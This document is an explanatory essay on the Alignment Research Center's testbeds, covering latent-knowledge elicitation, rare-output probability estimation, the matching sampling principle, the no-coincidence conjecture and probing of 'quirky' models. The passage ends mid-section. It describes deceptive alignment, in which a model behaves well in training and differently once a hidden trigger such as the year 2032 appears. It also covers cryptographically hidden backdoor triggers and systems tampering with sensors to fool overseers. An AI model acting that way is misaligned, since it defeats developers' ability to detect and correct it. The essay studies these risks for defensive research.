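# Testing alignment theory: low-probability estimation and the Alignment Research Center's other testbeds

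## The charge that theory-first alignment work cannot be tested

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want, and in particular to keep very capable systems from deceiving their developers or working against them. Most alignment researchers work by experiment. They train a model (a neural network, often one that produces text), observe its behavior, and change something. A smaller group starts from theory. They ask how a training method could go wrong on any system it might produce, including systems far more capable than today's, and try to fix the method on paper before anyone implements it.

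The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is one of the main organizations taking this approach. It is unrelated to the ARC Prize and the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. He had finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to an interview with him by Filan (2021).

Critics say that experiments cannot test theory-first alignment work. ARC and researchers close to it have responded with testbeds, which are small, well-defined problems on which ideas from the theory can be scored. Critics object for different reasons, and a good score is stronger evidence against some objections than others.

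### Working on paper first

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes on its website that it expects modern machine-learning techniques to lead to severe misalignment if developers scale them up to large enough computers and datasets. Developers may adapt before anything terrible happens, but ARC wants to have methods ready well in advance.

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano aims to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether a training method leads to this depends on what neural networks learn, how they generalise, and how this changes as they grow, none of which is known yet. Christiano looks for a method that works whatever the answers are, instead of running experiments to find them. He calls this solving the problem in the worst case. He drops a method as soon as he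 can tell a plausible story in which it produces egregious misalignment or cannot compete with ordinary training. The story can be quite exotic, as long as it contradicts nothing he knows about the world.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, and carries out sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally.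 Information that the system uses in this way but does not report is its latent knowledge.

The builder first proposes training the system to answer questions about simple scenes, where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. The breaker describes a system that has instead learned to give the answer a person watching the footage would give. On the simple scenes, its answers match the honest ones, so training does not favor honesty. But when the camera has been tampered with, it answers that the diamond is safe. This counterexample defeats the builder's proposal without anyone having to train a model.

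That speed is a large part of the appeal, because thinking of one failure story is much quicker than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he could tell no plausible failure story. He and his co-authors also fear that a method which works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. In a passage that appears in *AI risk intro 2 solving the problem*, Christiano argues that people usually solve technical problems by correcting their mistakes after failures, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the correction may come too late.

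ARC acknowledges on the same website that by working on paper, it may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models.

### What the critics object to

The bluntest version of the charge is that no experiment bears on the claims at all. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They run an AI company, Mechanize, and wrote the essay in reply to people who say that their work will destroy the world. They criticize the case for catastrophe in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and do not discuss ARC.

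Their argument applies only in part to ARC. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a catastrophe, and a prediction ought to have some consequences for existing systems. ARC's failure stories only describe how a method could fail, and no number of well-behaved models can refute that, so the stories are harder to test than the book's prediction. But ARC is looking for a method that works on every model, and a single counterexample would refute the claim that a given method does. In 2021, ARC had no such method to propose.

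A milder version of the complaint does concern ARC directly. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, published in December 2025, describes a two-week stay by a visitor with a background in statistical physics. The visitor had found ARC's latent-knowledge problem sensible as philosophy but hard to translate into concrete experiments on current models, and liked ARC's newer agenda because researchers can try it on toy problems. Another research group, EleutherAI, did look for ways to work on the latent-knowledge problem with real models, in a project described in its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

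In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects applied work to eventually outweigh theory by orders of magnitude, even if the theory succeeds. He sees a roughly even chance that no big theoretical insight is coming and that only empirical work matters. He also wants to measure things such as whether training an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as ordinary training or 101 times. This plan leaves most of the testing until last, which is reasonable, but it is a poor answer to anyone who wants to know sooner whether the theory is any good.

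Another complaint is that even when a theory is testable in principle, the people working on it may be unable to tell whether they made progress in the past year. The builder wins when the breaker runs out of ideas, but that may only mean that the breaker is tired. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was otherwise enthusiastic about the method, asked in the comments on Christiano's post how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, so his bar is low. With a bar that low, the breaker nearly always wins, and an outsider learns little about how close the builder came.

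The latent-knowledge work was vague in the same way. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be significantly closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it hard, but they gave no way to measure "significantly". Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals, and it reports that it received 197 and awarded $274,000. Those figures are a sign of interest, and perhaps of good ideas, but they don't measure progress on the problem.

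The clearest support for this charge comes from Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Competing with sampling* (2025), he writes that ARC used to want estimates of mathematical quantities deduced from their structure, but had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress" and no way to call a method good enough. ARC now wants its methods to do at least as well as random sampling, which anyone can check for a given method by experiment or proof. It calls the general conjecture that this is possible the matching sampling principle. Neyman concedes only that ARC lacked a benchmark, not that its earlier theory was untestable.

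The remaining complaint is that the failures would occur in systems that do not exist. Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares to theologians who spin theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings". ARC also concedes this point. Christiano and colleagues write that their worst-case problems would arise only with very capable AI, may never arise, and may be hard to study until the risk is near. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of the 2022 competition, likewise says that situations in which a model gives wrong answers "despite knowing better" may or may not come up in practice.

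Christiano had already answered a related objection, that his stories feature networks doing things no real network would do, such as simulating physics in fine detail. He replied that a technique which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complicated reasoning. He argued that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have a desirable property in *some* part, but less likely to have it in *every* part. This is a decent defence of using toy cases to rule out bad methods, but it gives much less reason to trust a method that passes them.

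### Why rare outputs

ARC therefore needed a quantity that is relevant to misalignment and whose correct value researchers can compute today. The first such quantity it tried on language models was the probability of a rare output.

Training mostly improves a model's average performance. A disastrous output that occurs on one input in a billion barely changes the average, so training does little to remove it, and testers who run the model a few million times will probably never see it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about a thousand times daily. The visitor to ARC suggested that society might want assurance that the probability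 of failure is nearer to $10^{-30}$, which no amount of running the model could provide.

ARC's own main reason is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers use to train and test a model and the inputs it receives after release. Wu and Hilton (2024) write in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a shift can make a model's worst-case behaviour much more likely. Behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs during testing may therefore be more common after release.

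ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it is in training, and behaves differently once it judges that it has been deployed. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), a senior researcher at ARC, gives a simple example. Suppose a model works out the year from each input, without its developers knowing. It behaves exactly as they want if the year is before 2032, but does something completely different once it concludes that 2032 has arrived. No genuine documents from 2032 exist during training, so the bad behavior almost never occurs then, but nearly every input will trigger it when 2032 actually comes.

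Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly, then training that behaviour away. For example, testers could change the dates on newspaper articles to make it seem to be 2032, and train the model against any bad behaviour that appears. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case in which adversarial training might fail. In the newspaper example, a capable model may notice that the forged articles are inconsistent. Hilton adds an argument from cryptography: hash functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so a model's trigger could in principle be one that no feasible search would find.

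Testers need less information to estimate a probability than to write a convincing article. They can fill in the name of the president in 2032 at random, along with every other detail they cannot know. Most of the resulting articles will be unconvincing. But if a few would convince the model, the probability of bad behaviour over the whole distribution is above zero, and a good enough method might detect this from the model's internals without producing a convincing article. Hilton imagines three neurons that each check one detail, and a later structure that causes the bad behaviour when all three fire together. Developers could then prefer models with a lower estimated probability of bad behaviour.

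One questioner in Hilton's audience asked why the probability of a catastrophe on ordinary inputs should be informative about its probability after the inputs shift. Hilton replied that every form of adversarial training depends on somebody thinking up plausible situations, but said he was not sure this was a very good answer. The doubt seems justified, because if the testers' input distribution leaves out the trigger, even a perfect estimate will be zero. Another questioner wondered whether the useful part was finding the "2032" check inside the model rather than estimating the probability. Hilton said ARC thinks of the problem as a way to motivate algorithms that search the model's structure for such possibilities. The testbed therefore scores the accuracy of an estimate, but the hoped-for safety gain would come from the search, and a method could in principle score well without doing that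 search.

Low-probability estimation has real advantages as a test. The researcher fixes a distribution of inputs, a model and a definition of the bad output, and the answer is one number. For a small model, Hilton's team could find that number by brute force, with about a billion runs, and then see how close a method using much less compute came. Researchers can do this without first agreeing about superintelligence. Defining a catastrophe in a real system remains a separate problem, as Hilton grants, and so does determining whether results on small models carry over to dangerous ones.

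### ARC's steps from 2021 to 2026

LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a forum index of posts by and about the organisation, supplies many of these dates.

- **2021.** Christiano founded ARC, which published its report on latent knowledge in December. That problem later became a testbed in the hands of other groups.
- **2022.** ARC awarded its prizes for latent-knowledge proposals in March. In November came a paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on an open problem that ARC then considered central to its approach.
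- **2023.** An evaluations team at ARC reported on tests of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous capabilities. That team is now a separate organisation, METR.
- **2024.** Christiano left in April. In October ARC published its testbed on rare outputs in small language models, and the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presented the work as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, deceptive alignment included.
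- **2025.** In April and May David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, published a series on obstacles in ARC's agenda, to which the Alignment Research Center drew attention on its own site. In November Neyman announced the new standard of competing with random sampling, along with early results on predicting the average output of random networks.
- **2026.** The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* described some 15 months in which the new standard had produced a host of concrete technical problems. The testbeds by now included tiny trained networks to explain and an open contest to beat sampling. By August Christiano was back as executive director, with Hilton as vice president of research, as he wrote in *Returning to ARC*.

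## What the theory claims and what would count against it

### ARC's intended route

*Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center post in which Neyman announced the new standard, starts from a simple scheme. Developers build a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and labels it catastrophic (1) or not (0). The detector might consist of several language models that investigate each output at length. Developers then use it for adversarial training. They search for a distribution of inputs that makes the model produce catastrophic outputs as often as possible, while training the model to produce them rarely on that distribution.

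Neyman sees two main problems with this. A model smarter than the detector could fool it. Even with a perfect detector, developers would still need the probability of a catastrophe on each distribution, which random sampling cannot estimate if catastrophes are rare. The trigger might even be an input that nobody can write down, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, which nobody has factored.

ARC works mostly on the second problem. Michael Winer, who wrote *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the route that ARC hopes to follow:

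1. Watch the training process and record structure in the network's weights as it appears.
2. Convert this record into an explanation, a formal description of the network that improves an estimator's accuracy.
3. Give the estimator the network, the explanation and a description of the inputs, and have it calculate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the network to lower that estimate.

The explanation can be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, because only an algorithm has to use it. If producing it takes as long as training the network, the total time doubles, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

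Winer lists five ingredients for this route. One of them, a set of tools for turning structure into explanations, depends on two separate claims, because a good explanation could exist and still be impossible to find. The route therefore depends on six claims in all:

- The estimation claim is that mechanistic estimates, which people deduce from a network's weights instead of its observed outputs, can match random sampling on typical random networks.
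- The explanation claim is that trained networks, which are far from typical random ones, have short explanations that make such estimates accurate again.
- The finding claim is that an algorithm can build these explanations during training, at a cost similar to that of training.
- The real-inputs claim is that the method still works when developers know the inputs only from examples, such as past conversations with a chatbot.
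- The safety claim is that the estimated quantity captures what people mean by a catastrophe.
- The anomaly claim is that developers can detect when an output looks good because of the wrong internal cause, as when the diamond seems safe only because someone tampered with the camera.

Winer marks the anomaly ingredient as optional, but it is also how ARC hopes to stop a clever model from fooling the detector.

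### Replacing samples with structure

Neyman illustrates the basic idea with a detector that checks three conditions, or predicates, and reports a catastrophe only if all three are true. Each is true on one input in a million. Suppose that an analysis of the model also shows the three to be independent. Then the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}\times 10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Random sampling would need roughly $10^{18}$ runs to find a single case. Measuring the three frequencies separately takes at least 3 million runs, a million for each. A million runs have a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million event, so a reliable estimate needs more. A hundred million runs per condition would measure each frequency to within about 10%, and the total would still be a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$.

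The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, their separate frequencies would be the same, but the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC's rule for such cases is the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as independent until somebody points out a reason they would be connected. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu set out the problem of making this rule precise. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Xu described a further hope, that a formal account of such reasoning would lead to a mathematical definition of an anomaly inside a network.

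Neyman illustrates the rule with a small circuit that outputs 1 if the bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and the bits $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. With random bits, each pair is both 1s with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit only needs three bits to be 1. The estimate is wrong because $x_2$ belongs to both pairs. Pointing this out gives the estimator a tiny explanation, which it can use to correct its answer.

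ARC calls estimates of this kind mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the word, but Winer's working rule is that an estimator should never assume that behavior it has not seen resembles behavior it has seen. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. In an example of Neyman's, a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on a hundred of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. Naive sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the inputs it has not checked. Even if the network does output 1 on every input, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can return 1.

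Deceptive alignment is the reason for this seemingly perverse standard, since a deceptively aligned model's good behavior on the samples is no guide to its behavior elsewhere. The three-predicate example is only partly mechanistic by this standard, because it takes the three separate frequencies from samples.

### The matching sampling principle

To state ARC's central conjecture precisely, write $M_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with architecture $M$ and weights $\theta$ on the input $x$, with the catastrophe detector included in the network. An estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ receives the weights, an explanation $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Neyman's first version says that for every architecture there is an estimator, such that for every choice of weights there is an explanation of length at most $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the estimator is mechanistic, runs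 in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right),$$

and has a squared error of at most

$$\left(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2\le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The bounds on time and expected squared error are what naive sampling achieves by averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, for instance, the estimator may take as long as about 10,000 runs. If the network answers yes on half its inputs and no on the rest, the estimate can be off by half a percentage point.

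Neyman supports this claim with an imagined circuit that has 100 input bits. Its average output should be 0.5 by a simple argument, but is 0.49, a gap that ten thousand samples would reveal. He argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a cause, and that the explanation can include that cause. Several gates might share inputs, as in the small circuit above. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the explanation only has to include the fact that the other ninety bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself.

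This first version has a loophole. The explanation can simply contain the correct average, which the estimator then copies out. Neyman closes it by giving the network a second input $c$, the context. The estimator must now predict the average output for a randomly chosen context, and the explanation has to be fixed before anyone chooses $c$. There are far too many contexts for a short explanation to list all their answers. The error bound becomes an average over contexts:

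$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\left(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

This is the version that ARC stands behind. The estimation claim is the special case in which the random context consists of all the network's weights, so nothing is left to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with this case. ARC's method there is cumulant propagation, which passes means, covariances and their higher-order analogues through the network layer by layer.

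The principle is only that an explanation exists, which is little help to a developer who cannot find it. Neyman therefore adds a "train and explain" version. Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a random seed $s$ into weights. For every such $T$, there should be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation, in time at most proportional to that of $T$. The estimator receives $T(s)$ and $E(s)$, and its average error over seeds and contexts has to match that of sampling. In effect, $E$ follows the training run and builds up the explanation as $T$ trains the network.

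The estimator has to accept the explanation without checking it. Suppose that $T$ tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is improbably high. $E$ can record this, but there may be no short proof of it from the weights. Neyman considers a version in which the estimator checks explanations, but it would take up to $|\theta|$ times as long to run, and he does not expect that to be practical.

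Matching sampling would do little for safety. If a catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$ and the budget is a million runs, naive sampling will almost certainly find nothing and return zero. An estimator that always returned zero would also satisfy the error bound, which at this budget allows an error of $10^{-12}$, a million times the probability. Neyman hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will easily beat it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. ARC's plan needs this further step, which the principle does not include.

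### Why ARC wants to watch training

Most interpretability researchers study networks that have already been trained. ARC doubts that this can work in the worst case, because of a cryptographic idea called indistinguishability obfuscation. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no feasible computation can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Winer says most cryptographers believe that such obfuscators exist. He describes them as hiding everything about a program except its inputs and outputs, which is somewhat stronger than the standard definition and impossible for some programs. The standard version still gives reason for ARC's doubt, since a network is a program and somebody could in principle scramble its weights.

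Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu worked out one consequence in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a 2024 paper from the Alignment Research Center. In the paper, an attacker changes what a function does on a secret, randomly chosen input, called the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. A defender sees the changed function and must recognize the trigger when it turns up as an input. The paper proves that an efficient defense exists whenever the function comes from a class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. It also proves that no efficient defense exists for polynomial-size circuits in general, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite the paper to support the point that, in the worst case, cryptography can hide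 the workings of an arbitrary AI model.

The defender in this game sees only the finished function. ARC hopes to get around the result by tracking the network during training. Winer envisions an explanation that gains each fact as the model learns it. If the model's plan for a catastrophe relied on chemistry unknown to people, the estimator would have that chemistry too. He believes that extracting all such facts from the finished weights would be infeasible.

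This is a good reason to prefer watching, but it doesn't show that watching works. The theorem is about deliberately hidden triggers and doesn't settle whether ordinary training ever produces anything so unreadable. ARC worries about this mainly because it wants a method that works in the worst case.

### Whether anything could refute the principle

Without the word "mechanistic", the matching sampling principle would be almost trivial, because naive sampling meets the time bound and, on average, the error bound. The principle's substance therefore depends on a word that ARC has not defined. Neyman's rough test is whether an algorithm avoids random sampling, though Neyman says this is not entirely correct. Winer allows a mechanistic estimator to select at random which parts of a system to examine, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them to the rest.

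Neyman says that people at ARC have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their research. That may well be true, but a critic who found a counterexample would have to ask ARC whether it counted.

The principle is even harder to refute because it is a claim that an explanation exists for every network. Researchers who look for one and fail may have searched badly. To refute the principle, they would have to show that no short explanation works with any mechanistic estimator. The "train and explain" version has the same weakness, since it is a claim that an explaining algorithm exists for every training algorithm and does not include a method for constructing one.

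ARC's standard reply when a heuristic fails is that there must be a better one. For example, Winer considers estimating how many numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. A simple heuristic is that half of them do, and that the answer for one number gives no information about the answer for another. Nobody has proved this independence. Winer claims only that if it is false, some other heuristic argument will explain the failure and correct the estimate.

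This attitude has served mathematicians well. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1, which looks like an outrageous coincidence. Mathematicians can explain this heuristically, although the only known proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. But if people respond to every failure by looking for a better argument, no particular failure can show that there isn't one.

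Particular algorithms are much easier to test. If ARC proposes an estimator for random networks of a given shape, anyone can compare its accuracy with that of sampling, using the same amount of computation for each. Repeated failures would be evidence against the estimation claim, though not a refutation. The most ambitious case in Neyman's post is random computer programs. The estimator gets no explanation in this case, so it would probably have to search for structure by itself, but it must still approach the right answer as its running time grows.

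### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC has something closer to a testable statement for the explanation claim. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Neyman published in February 2025, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to explain why. ARC formulated its own version of the principle as a conjecture in 2023, and its belief in the whole agenda rests partly on its belief in that conjecture.

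The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are circuits built from gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. Let $C:\{0,1\}^{3n}\to\{0,1\}^{3n}$ be such a circuit, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that

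- for every $C$ with the property $P(C)$, there is a $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ with $V(C,\pi)=1$;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits $C$, no such $\pi$ exists.

Take $n=10$. About a million 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of the inputs, each has a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that ends in ten zeros too. One expects about a thousand such cases. The chance of getting none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. For general $n$ it is

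$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that there is some such reason whenever a circuit has the property, and that a short string can express the reason well enough to distinguish the circuit from nearly all random ones.

With 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean roughly that whenever no input to a circuit meets some easily checked condition, there is a short proof that none does. ARC and most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. The 99% makes the verifier $V$'s task easier, because $V$ can accept any circuit whose structure *might* cause the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. The same calculation gives this circuit a chance of about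 $1/e$, or 37%, of having the property, so $V$ should accept it whether or not it does.

A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that nobody could prove the conjecture false, because a counterexample would need a proof that certain circuits have the property $P$, and that proof could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive counterexamples. Somebody could still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying the circuit.

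An outright disproof would nevertheless be extraordinarily hard. The conjecture is true if NP = coNP, so disproving it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. A disproof that assumes standard conjectures is more realistic. Proving the conjecture looks no easier. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

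The evidence so far is thin. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to a reply in the same discussion. Neyman reports supporting evidence from experiments with small circuits, where the circuits with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. He grants that this may not hold for large circuits.

Several commenters objected that some mathematical facts have no reason, and that with enough chances a coincidence will eventually happen. Hilton answered that the conjecture allows for the number of chances. Ten bits can specify roughly a thousand possibilities, so an event with a probability of 1% should happen in about ten of them, and those ten cases need no explanation. ARC chose a property so improbable that, for large $n$, one would not expect any circuit to have it by luck. This answers the objection about coincidence, but some structure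 may be real and still have no short description.

Dunbar and Aaronson moved the conjecture to neural networks. They first asked when a random network behaves like a random function, giving nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that this happens exactly when the activation function, the nonlinear step at each neuron, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs:

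$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}[\sigma(z)]=0.$$

The tanh function qualifies, but the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, qualifies only if shifted downwards. In deep ReLU networks, the outputs for different inputs grow increasingly alike.

Their conjecture concerns a random tanh network $C:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^n$ with hidden width $n$, depth $\Theta(\log n)$ and Gaussian weights. $P(C)$ is now the statement that no input in $\{-1,1\}^n$ gives an output whose $n$ entries are all negative. The conditions on $V$ and $\pi$ are the same as before. They describe themselves as "agnostic" about whether the conjecture is true.

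This version seems to need correcting as worded. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an all-negative output. If the outputs behave as if independent, about $1/e$ of random networks, or 37%, would have the property that no input gives an all-negative output. No verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. If the property instead required that no input make the first $n/2$ output entries all negative, it would again be extremely rare.

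Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is true and the verifier is accurate, that would be evidence that rare behavior leaves detectable structure in a network. If the conjecture is false, they argue, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect to find them inside AI models. Neyman says that a false conjecture may lead ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction, unless the fault is only in how ARC worded the statement. Hilton adds that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common among random circuits. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Glauber De Bona (2025) proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of those would refute either the conjecture or the assumption.

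All of this concerns the explanation claim. The conjecture does not state that anyone can find the advice string in a reasonable time. Neyman concedes that a verifier could satisfy the conjecture with strings that do not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

### Toy examples, and the claims without a sharp test

ARC's best guess is that an explanation of a network should be some form of compression, a shorter program that generates the network. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network, so in principle a short program describes it completely. But that program takes a very long time to run, and Winer suggests that a useful explanation might add a series of longer programs that run faster.

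Winer calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". This is a much more usable test of the explanation and finding claims than a proof about all possible verifiers, because researchers can attempt small problems now. But Winer names no problems and sets no deadline, so ARC will have to decide when the failures have gone on too long.

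ARC has spent very little time on the real-inputs claim. Winer lets developers use samples to learn about the inputs but not about the model. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, but the inputs come from the outside world, which isn't shaped to fool them unless somebody has poisoned the data. In his simplest case, the input follows a bell curve of known width and unknown center. Developers estimate the center from samples and calculate the model's average output over the whole curve, which is more accurate than averaging its outputs on the samples.

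The gain can be large for rare events. If values follow a bell curve, a hundred samples locate its center to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is typically enough to estimate the chance of a value five standard deviations above the center to within a factor of two, whereas sampling would take about 3.5 million draws on average to produce one. But no such formula is known for the text people type into a chatbot. A fair test would fix the assumed distribution in advance and compare the resulting estimates with counts on real text.

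The safety claim is less developed and harder to test. Winer wants a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and he considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He expects years to pass before ARC can test techniques for it. One commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* suspected that no output will be catastrophic by itself, in which case a detector that labels outputs one at a time would miss the harm. Comparing the estimate with samples could not reveal this mistake, because both would measure the wrong thing.

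For the anomaly claim, ARC has at least a plan. Neyman would explain why the detector usually reports no catastrophe on the training inputs, and then build an anomaly detector $A$ that outputs 1 when it reports none for an unusual reason. Developers would train the model $M$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max\{C(M(x)),A(x)\}\right],$$

where $C$ is now the catastrophe detector and $D$ the distribution of inputs. The model would then do badly both when it causes a catastrophe and when it hides one. The difficulty is in saying what an unusual reason is. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic. Experimenters can measure how well a particular anomaly detector performs, but until ARC says what the general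 claim is, a bad result will count only against that detector.

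## Detecting what a model knows but does not report

The latent-knowledge problem concerns models that know more than the people checking them. Researchers can't test such a case directly, because they wouldn't know which of the model's answers to mark wrong. Christiano also conceded, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), that existing models do not pose hard instances of the problem. Researchers at other organizations therefore created a gap between what models know and what they answer, by training them to answer questions with known answers wrongly when the context contained a certain marker. They then looked for the right answers in the models' activations, the internal values a network computes while processing an input.

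### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, assembled 12 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as arithmetic, cities and the tone of reviews. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice", and to follow a rule that produces plausible mistakes when it contains "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 21 + 34 = 55 and accepts 21 + 34 = 65. He places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The team, from EleutherAI and the University of Washington, fine-tuned eight language models on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. The largest had 12 billion parameters.

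They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained each probe on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of a set) and tested it on Bob's hard questions (the hardest quarter). This imitates a situation where people can check only the easy answers and have to rely on the model for the rest.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts might learn to detect the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. Researchers cannot tell which from Alice's prompts, because the model answers those correctly. The builder in ARC's game failed because of a similar ambiguity. Here, however, researchers can measure what the probe has learned by testing it on Bob's prompts, where the model's answer differs from the right one.

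The score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On average, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 at telling right from wrong, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best method, which ran each question once with each possible answer attached and compared the activations, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. It therefore recovered

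$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

of the gap, or 75% on the unrounded figures. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some probes on later layers tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, judging this only on questions like those in its training data.

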